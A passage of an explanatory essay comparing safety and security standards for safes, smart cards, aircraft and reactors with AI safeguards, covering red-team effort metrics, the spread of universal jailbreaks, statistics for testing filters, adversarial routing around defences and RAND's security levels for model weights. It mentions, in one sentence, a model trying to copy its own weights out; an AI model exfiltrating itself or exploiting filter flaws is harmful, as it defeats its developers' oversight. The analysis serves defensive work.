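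Certified products have failed badly. In 2017, researchers showed that a certified code library from the chip maker Infineon produced RSA keys far weaker than their length implied, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. The industry addresses gaps in testing with a shared list of attacks. ENISA's document includes a catalogue compiled by chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies, and evaluators have to consider at least the attacks in it. The document's history in Common Criteria (2013) lists revisions in 2007, 2009, 2012 and 2013. CARDIS (2012), a presentation at a smart-card research conference, describes agreement on which attacks to try and how to interpret the results as among the most important work in the field. A shared list brings weaker laboratories closer to the level of the best ones, but it can't include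 attacks that nobody has thought of.

### What carries over to AI red-teaming

An AI developer that reports hours of expert testing could follow the example of safe testing and also state how skilled the testers were, what tools they had, what they knew about the filter, what counted as success and which time was included. Without these details, the hours mean little. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard for planning security evaluations in this way, with defined skill levels for evaluators and an estimated amount of work for each task. Giving the testers the equivalent of a safe's blueprints, such as a description of how the filter works, would make the result a more conservative estimate, since real attackers would usually know less.

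Smart-card evaluators also account for privileged access when they score an attack. A developer may lend them *open samples*, versions of the product that let them switch off some of its protections and find weak spots faster. The evaluators then score the attack twice. The first score rates the attack as performed and adds points for how hard it would be to obtain an open sample. The second estimates the score for an attacker without one. In most cases the lower score counts. Red teams that work with an unfiltered version of a model, or can see the filter's internal scores, could report their results in the same two ways.

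Limits on attempts carry over less well to AI systems. In the login code example, an attacker guessing once a second would need about 42 minutes, and the lockout makes this 60 times as long, or 42 hours. An AI developer can similarly slow attackers by banning accounts that keep triggering the filter. But an attacker who runs 60 accounts at once is back to 42 minutes, and opening another account is much easier than getting another safe to practise on.

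The biggest difference between safes and AI safeguards is that jailbreaks can be copied with no effort. Burglars who learn a trick for opening a TL-30 safe still have to carry tools to each safe and work on it without being caught. A posted universal jailbreak is more like the master key shared by every card. If finding an attack takes F hours, repeating it takes R hours and N people each use it once, the average effort per use is F/N + R. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and five minutes to use. If only the finder uses it, the effort is just over 1,000 hours. If 10,000 people use it, the average is six minutes plus five, or 11 minutes. The safeguard would meet a 1,000-hour threshold for finding an attack in both cases. For a model with millions of users, a developer would also need to measure how quickly a working jailbreak spreads.

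AI developers that run a model on their own servers can respond to a published attack faster than makers of safes and smart cards can. They can update the filter for every user at once, possibly within hours. ENISA assumes that a generation of smart cards stays in use for three to five years, and a safe may last much longer, so a published attack on either can remain useful for a long time. It is therefore worth measuring how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone publishes it, as well as how long it took to find. If people can download the model and run it themselves, the developer cannot update their copies, and the jailbreak keeps working on them indefinitely.

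## Reactors and aircraft: numerical limits on accident risk

Testers of safes and smart cards measure how well a product resists deliberate attack. Engineers who protect aircraft and reactors against accidents deal with failures that do not depend on anyone's intent, such as worn pumps and corroded wires, so they can estimate how often a failure will happen and set a limit on that rate.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

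US rules for large airliners require catastrophic system failures, which would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". This means that each type of catastrophic failure should happen on average no more than once in a billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, traces this figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s.

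British officials began with the accident rate of the time, which they put at about one severe accident per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from faults in the design of the aircraft's systems. Such faults should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that every hazard on the aircraft added up to less than this proved impractical, so the officials assumed that there were no more than 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

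10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was assumed for convenience. If an aircraft had 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many catastrophes as the officials intended. The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That is good evidence for the whole design method, but it doesn't show that this particular limit is the right one.

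The method also includes rules that don't depend on the calculated probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer that calculates a rate below one in a billion still doesn't comply if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA says that the figures apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards and are not targets for the accident rate. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment because too many events can lead to an evacuation to calculate a probability. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or pass specific reliability tests.

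To estimate rates this low, manufacturers combine the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose an aircraft needs only one of its two hydraulic pumps to fly, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But suppose 1% of pump failures come from contaminated fluid that stops both pumps. The chance of losing both is then at least 10⁻⁵ × 0.01, or one in 10 million, 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a maintenance error repeated on both pumps or a fire near both pumps.

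### The safety goals for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started later and used a different comparison. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, a member of the agency's reactor safety committee staff, explains that nobody had a method for calculating the overall accident risk of a US power reactor until 1975. Before then, regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection, without saying how much risk remained.

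After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the committee proposed several numerical limits, including one based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant was estimated to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed that a nuclear plant cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

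The NRC's final policy, adopted in 1986, compares the risk from a reactor with the risks people already face. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first limit is 5 in 10 million a year. If cancer from other causes kills 20 in 10,000 a year, the second limit is 2 in a million a year.

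The NRC judged 0.1% low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

These health risks are hard to calculate because they depend on the weather, the local population and how far radioactive material spreads. Engineers therefore often use a simpler figure, the chance of severe damage to the reactor's core. The 1983 trial version of the policy set this at less than one in 10,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would expect one damaged core per century. The commissioners dropped the figure from the 1986 policy but in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". For new designs, they also accepted a one in ten chance that the containment building would fail after core damage. Together, the two figures allow a release from a failed containment about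 once in 100,000 reactor-years.

That is ten times the frequency allowed by another guideline in the 1986 policy, under which a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The policy didn't define a large release. NRC staff worked on a definition for several years and found that any they chose would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. The commissioners let them stop in 1993.

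The calculated risk of a plant can also change a great deal without any change to the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. After recalculation, it was twice as likely. With a change that large, a plant whose recalculated risk was a fifth of a limit could have exceeded the limit under the first calculation.

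### What "adequate protection" means in law

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. This legal standard is separate from the safety goals, and Congress did not define it. Its meaning matters to plant owners because it determines whether the NRC can consider the cost of a safety measure.

The main ruling on this is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). Under an NRC rule, the benefits of most changes it ordered to plants that already had a licence had to justify their cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the Act never allows the NRC to consider cost. The court took the middle position from the dispute over aircraft attacks, that the NRC may consider cost only for measures that go beyond adequate protection. The NRC must impose adequate protection on every plant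 "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". The court struck down the rule because it let cost influence what counted as adequate protection.

The D.C. Circuit held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, but it did not say how much risk is allowed. It called adequate protection "not a self-defining concept", so the NRC has to define it.

The NRC issued a new rule in 1988 that excludes cost from any decision about what is adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that without "objective criteria" for telling necessary improvements from optional ones, nothing would stop the agency from considering cost anyway. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989) even though it lacked such criteria, but left room for later challenges to particular uses of the rule.

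A year later the commissioners decided not to use the safety goals to define adequate protection. According to the NRC history, they called adequate protection a "case by case finding" about a particular plant and site and saw no need for a general definition. They also thought risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In practice, the agency presumes that a plant is adequately protected if it complies with the regulations. Its advisory committee wanted to use the goals to judge the regulations, by checking whether the plants built under those regulations met the goals as a group.

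The Union of Concerned Scientists reasonably worried that an official who finds a safety measure too expensive can call it an improvement beyond adequate protection, and that an outsider has no number with which to prove otherwise. But with a numerical definition, people might just have argued about the calculations instead, and the Watts Bar figures suggest that a plant's owner could have found a favourable calculation. The NRC can leave "adequate protection" undefined partly because it has detailed regulations and inspectors can check whether plants comply. US officials had no comparable rules when they decided in June 2026 that the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 were "appropriate".

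### How safe is safe enough?

The British aviation officials started from the existing accident rate, and the NRC started from the risks that Americans already faced. Both assumed that existing risks are some guide to acceptable ones. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, had made a general argument for this assumption in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969).

Starr reasoned that society reaches an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of a technology by trial and error, so an analyst can find that balance in the historical record. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as flying, hunting and using electricity, measuring benefit by the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He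 also found that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit raises the accepted risk about eightfold.

The weak point is the assumption that people accept the risks they bear. Workers may not know that a chemical is dangerous, or may have no other job available. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, directly about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, smoking and skiing. The participants rated the risk and benefit of each and said how safe it ought to be.

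The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's view that society had already found an acceptable balance. Their ratings of current risk were also only weakly related to their ratings of benefit. But they were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had thought, and they set stricter limits on risks that people don't choose. They also cared about other things, including whether a risk was familiar and whether it could kill many people at once.

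A survey of seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent a country, and people's answers may depend on how the question is worded. Still, Fischhoff and colleagues had shown that an official who takes today's death rate as acceptable is making a choice on other people's behalf. That choice is even harder for AI, which has no long accident record to start from. The people most at risk from a virus made with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot, so on either account the limit should be strict.

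### What testing can prove

Once someone has chosen a limit, the next problem is to show that a system meets it. The most direct way is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

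(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without failure, and a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, strictly speaking the count has to start again, because the product has changed.

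The same formula works for hours of operation. To show by testing alone that a type of failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. Flying continuously, a single aircraft would take about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand aircraft would take about 342 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a program that has run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions, someone with no other information should give it only about a one in two chance of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure is therefore a reason to expect roughly another thousand, but very little evidence about the next million. A much more optimistic conclusion requires being fairly confident in the program before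 the test, and that confidence needs its own evidence. They also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that combining them helps but is not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers whether redundancy could reduce the testing needed to show a very low failure rate. With two pumps, a manufacturer can test each one until it has shown a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, then multiply the rates to estimate how often both will fail. The same calculation is valid for two programs written by separate teams only if the programs fail independently, and programmers may well make the same mistake in the same difficult part of the task. Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence at such low rates would take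 about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

### A worked example for an AI filter

Suppose a developer sends its filter 3,000 harmful requests and the filter blocks all of them. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 get through. If the model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, this result is still consistent with almost one getting through every day.

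The developer decides it can tolerate one success a year. With 365,000 harmful requests a year, the success rate has to be below 1 in 365,000, so the filter must block about 1.1 million test requests in a row. Software can generate and send that many, but someone also has to make sure the requests are realistic and that whoever or whatever judges the answers doesn't overlook a success.

The requests also have to be independent, which is harder to achieve. If the developer produced its 1.1 million requests by rewording 300 originals, and the filter tends to treat all versions of an original alike, the test may provide little more information than 300 independent trials. The bound is then 1 in 100, or ten successes a day. Treating all 1.1 million requests as independent would then make the evidence look more than 3,000 times as strong as it is.

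So far the example has assumed that users send harmful requests at random. That assumption may be accurate enough for people who ask a harmful question once and give up when the filter refuses.

### Why attackers break the calculation

Suppose the filter has a flaw that lets through any harmful request written as a crossword clue. Only 1 in 10 million ordinary harmful requests is written this way, so the failure rate is far below the developer's limit, and a test with 1.1 million ordinary requests has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. But an attacker who discovers the flaw can use it every time, so the average failure rate on ordinary requests doesn't predict how often the filter will fail against an attacker.

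More random testing doesn't solve this, because it would lower the estimate of the average but reveal little about how hard the flaw is to find on purpose. A red team does search on purpose, so developers report its results in hours of effort. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to those hours because it requires independent samples, and ten testers who all try the same ideas for a month don't provide ten independent samples of what attackers might do.

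The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because, according to the NRC history, there was "no basis for measuring risk" in such cases. It handles sabotage separately, by requiring every plant to be ready for a defined attacker.

After 2001, some US agencies tried to calculate the risk of terrorist attacks, often with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008) that the formula can badly mislead. One of his objections is that the factors depend on each other, because attackers are more likely to attack when they think they will succeed.

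An invented example shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that attackers know about a flaw in a filter. If they know, they attack with probability 0.9 and succeed with probability 0.9. If they don't, both probabilities are 0.1. An analyst who averages threat and vulnerability separately gets 0.5 for each, and multiplies them to get a 25% chance of a successful attack. The true chance is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 41%.

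Attackers also respond to the defence. *Nature Plays with Dice – Terrorists Do Not* (Golany et al., 2009) shows that a defender against chance events should spend money where it reduces expected damage most, whereas a defender against an opponent who looks for the weakest point should reduce the worst exposure first, even if it has rarely caused trouble before.

Suppose people can reach an AI model through a website or an API. The website receives 90% of harmful requests, and the filter misses 2% of the harmful requests on each route. The developer has the resources to cut the miss rate by one percentage point on one route, or by half a point on both.

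| What the developer improves | Misses if requests keep arriving as before | Misses if attackers move to the weaker route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| The website only | 1.1% | 2% |
| The programmers' connection only | 1.9% | 2% |
| Both routes by half as much | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Improving the website achieves nothing against attackers who move elsewhere, even though it is clearly the best option when judged on past traffic. A developer that made the improvement and watched its own logs might even see the miss rate fall for a while and conclude that the money was well spent.

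### The case for estimating anyway

A developer can still use probability, as Cox did. He recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. These models require estimates of what the attacker wants and knows. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended a wider use of probabilities for terrorism, alongside other methods. A defender who doesn't know which target an attacker prefers can state that uncertainty as a probability, even if the attacker doesn't choose at random.

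The number of attackers also affects how well misuse can be forecast. Banks can forecast next month's card fraud fairly well, even though every fraudster is trying to evade their controls, because thousands of attempts average out and the banks see the results quickly. AI-assisted scams may be similar. Attempts to start a pandemic are different because there may be only a handful of serious ones in a decade, and one success would be a disaster.

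Experience with reactors supports a modest version of the defence. Senior NRC staff who reviewed the 1983 goals found risk calculations very valuable for deciding which safety problems to deal with first, but warned that regulators should normally combine them with traditional safety reviews. In 1987 the agency's advisory committee wrote of a "fundamental inability" to calculate risk precisely, but still expected the calculations to make regulators' decisions more consistent. A calculation that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show that one pump accounts for most of the danger.

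A company that releases a model accepts some chance of serious harm, whether or not it states that chance as a number. If it does, other people can at least object that the number is too high.

### Proposals for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, described two ways AI companies could use such limits. A company could estimate a model's risk and compare it directly with a limit, as an aircraft manufacturer does. Or it could use the limit earlier, to work out which capabilities would make the risk too high, and then test for those capabilities. The paper recommended relying mainly on the second approach for now, because estimates of AI risk were not reliable enough to decide a release on their own.

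European policy has since taken a similar approach. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk and say which are acceptable. Companies must define these tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of the resulting harm. A company can therefore follow the code without stating how many deaths a year it would tolerate.

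Researchers have tried to produce the missing estimates. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% under the assumption that AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4% under the assumption that governments also required DNA manufacturers to screen orders and AI companies to safeguard their models.

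If AI causes the whole increase, the rise of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 0.012 × 100,000, or 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the 0.1 points that remain with safeguards amount to at least 100. The imaginary company in the first section tolerated one death per decade. Even with safeguards, the expected harm would be a thousand times higher, though all AI developers together would cause it, not one company.

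The difference between 0.3% and 0.4% probably shouldn't be taken very seriously, because the experts disagreed with each other by far more than that. It also can't be tested soon. By the 3/n rule, the world would have to go 750 years without such an epidemic to show that the annual chance was below 0.4%. The larger difference, between 1.5% and 0.4%, is more useful. It suggests that the median expert expected the safeguards to remove most of the added risk, and a government could act on that without putting much trust in either figure.

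Cyberattacks are more common, so estimates of their risk draw on more data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts supplied some of the estimates and language models simulating experts supplied others, all based on an AI system's scores on hacking tests. The attack models then combine these estimates many thousands of times to give a range of possible harm.

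This addresses part of Cox's objection, because the number of attackers can change with what the AI makes possible. The ranges still reflect what the experts and the simulated experts believed, and a simulated expert may share its mistakes with every other copy. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft came after decades of accident records. An AI developer that adopted a similar figure today could divide it among its models and the ways of misusing them, as the British officials divided theirs, but it would have to guess how much harm AI already causes and how many ways there are to misuse it.

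## AI model weights: security levels named after attackers

To protect model weights from theft, AI companies start by describing the attacker instead of setting a limit on how often failures may happen. The design basis threat for nuclear plants also describes an attacker.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it without restrictions. The thief might work out the architecture, which is the way the model's parts fit together, from the weights.

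Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that generating text costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), which works out to less than $7 per million words. Nobody can reverse a leak, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

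The advantage shrinks with time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, and with no change in the price of computing, a rival could match a $78 million model for about $10 million two years later. So weights may need their strongest protection for only a few years. A thief would also gain most during those years, because few others would have models with the same abilities.

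Weights are easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that they take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and copying them unnoticed is hard.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. With their help, it defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5.

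| Attacker | Team | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker starts with | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stop these attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professional | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2: likely stop most of them |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | SL3: likely stop them |
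| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: likely stop most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operation by a top cyber power | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: plausibly stop most of them |

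The resources define each class, and the names are only examples of who might have them.

RAND then listed 38 ways to help steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts scored how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against an attack generally belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, if reading a computer's stray radio signals scored 1 for the first three classes and 3 for OC4, shielding against it would first appear in SL4. RAND found eight attacks that were probably feasible only for the top two classes. It adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts, so the levels also reflect a good deal of judgment.

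None of the definitions gives a probability, so "likely" and "most" are hard to interpret precisely. Security that stopped 90% of OC4 operations would stop most of them, but if a developer faced ten independent operations a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year, though against many different targets.

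### What a level requires

At SL3, the developer must assume that an attacker may already be inside the company. It keeps the weights in a few central places and gives fewer people access. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives them the design and code. Any attack has to get through at least two independent layers of security.

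SL5 requires eight such layers, plus everything in the lower levels. Outside of production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody enters the room unsupervised. If an attacker has a one in two chance of getting through each layer, two layers let through one attack in four and eight let through one in 256. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. One administrator who controls all eight would make it invalid, as contaminated fluid did for the two hydraulic pumps.

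RAND introduces a measure at SL4 in which the developer builds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. This limit is unusually easy to express as a number. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 231 days, which gives the developer time to notice. That speed still lets out roughly 17,000 words a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

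The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They were also split on whether a developer had to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

### How companies and regulators use the idea

Each developer has to decide in its own safety policy which models need which protection, because RAND's levels don't specify this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the 12 published policies and finds that 11 cover the security of weights.

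Google DeepMind's framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its security recommendations for these models refer to RAND's levels by name, so they are based on the attackers in RAND's table.

Anthropic's policy set out its own list of attackers in its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) security standard. The company first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The critical forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the standard, which commits Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers "internal employees", "corporate espionage teams", "terrorist organizations", "hacktivists", "organized cybercrime groups" and "criminal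 hacker groups". It covers state-sponsored programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", and it excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves more of the choice to the company. Each signatory sets a security goal stating which attackers its security should stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do. The code doesn't specify the attackers' budgets or team sizes, so two companies could both comply while preparing for quite different attackers.

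### The insider dispute of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, from the attackers its ASL-3 standard must guard against. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it still covered an engineer who decided alone to sell the weights. Critics read the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider as including any employee with access to the computers that process the weights.

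Critics also objected to the timing of the change, because Anthropic announced about a week later that the standard was in effect. Outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats", which suggests that it took these threats seriously but didn't think its existing controls covered them well enough.

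There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Someone has to maintain the machines that hold the weights, and guarding against those people requires constant supervision, which slows everyone down. A policy that admits this gap is also more useful than one that promises protection the company can't provide. But RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team, and its experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A company that stops only insiders without such access has not reached SL3, even if it calls its standard ASL-3.

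A second argument was about who counts as an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* pointed out that "corporate espionage teams" would include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres that Anthropic relies on. Some of these companies' staff could therefore get at the machines that hold Anthropic's weights. An Anthropic employee replied that the May amendment had put this threat out of scope. The post's author disagreed, arguing that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own employees, and at most its contractors too.

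Testing Anthropic's systems could not have settled this second argument. Even if a red team showed that a data centre technician could copy the weights, the two sides would still disagree about whether that broke the promise. RAND avoids some of this ambiguity by defining attackers by their resources, but it too sets no budget or team size for insiders and says only that they have "significant" access.

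### Has anyone reached the upper levels?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a later report, which found that neither data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to keep model weights from nation-state attackers. The report relied partly on conversations with people in the field, which are hard for outsiders to check.

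Some developers may have failed to meet even much lower levels. A leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working towards SL5, said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected companies to end the practice. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers.

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on such remarks because no level has an accepted public test. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer could implement every measure listed and still leave a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. Strong software security also doesn't make up for a guard who takes bribes.

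A more direct test would be to hire a team to act as the assumed attacker, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does in its mock attacks. This is affordable for the outside attackers in OC3, since each operation takes ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million. One successful theft would reveal a serious weakness, but one failed attempt would be little evidence of security. To be 95% confident that the developer stops at least 90% of such operations, testers would need 29 failed attempts in a row, by the same method that gives the 3/n rule. At six months and $1 million each, 29 consecutive attempts would cost $29 million and take more than 14 years, and the developer would have changed its systems many times by then. An OC5 test isn't feasible, because a hired team can't legally tap a country's phone network or spend decades placing agents.

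Existing security standards fill only part of the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI data centre. Shutting down part of the centre to contain a suspected break-in is also costly because it leaves expensive computers idle.

For an online workshop in July 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a standard for SL5 and a framework from the US government's AI testing centre. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), reports that NIST has also published a first draft that analyses threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

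### Revising the levels and building SL5

RAND's original levels cover only theft of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename these WSL1 to WSL5 and add five levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make models better or cheaper. Insights are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes applying RAND's levels to attacks that secretly alter a model to serve someone else. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent this because the attacker needs to get something in.

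The most detailed plan for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on work that companies have to start years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and developing specially designed chips.

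Under the draft, the company develops and trains its models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights are kept in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and signed can run there. Large transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Only staff with the highest of five clearances can enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

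Such isolation would severely harm a company that earns its money from a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose most valuable models would be used mostly inside the company. The case for SL5 is much weaker for a model whose value depends on millions of people using it.

The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in the training data. According to the draft, the security offered with current commercial AI chips isn't designed to withstand physical attack. The draft counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

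RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, presenting an SL5 design that it says developers could build today with proven technology. In 2024, RAND thought that serving a model to users at SL5 still needed more research. The new design is for running trained models in areas such as national security and emergency response, so it doesn't solve the problems of training them. It also doesn't show how well a finished centre would withstand a thousand skilled attackers.

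### The same budget buys a stronger attacker

RAND scored what each attacker could do in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the five attacker definitions with the same team sizes and budgets, and Thiergart and colleagues repeat the figures of a thousand people and a billion dollars. If AI tools help a small team do more, an attacker who fits the same definition will be more capable than RAND's scores indicate.

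Nevo, who led the 2024 study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers who have fewer resources. If a criminal group got past the safeguards of a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5, it could have help that RAND's experts expected only state attackers to have.

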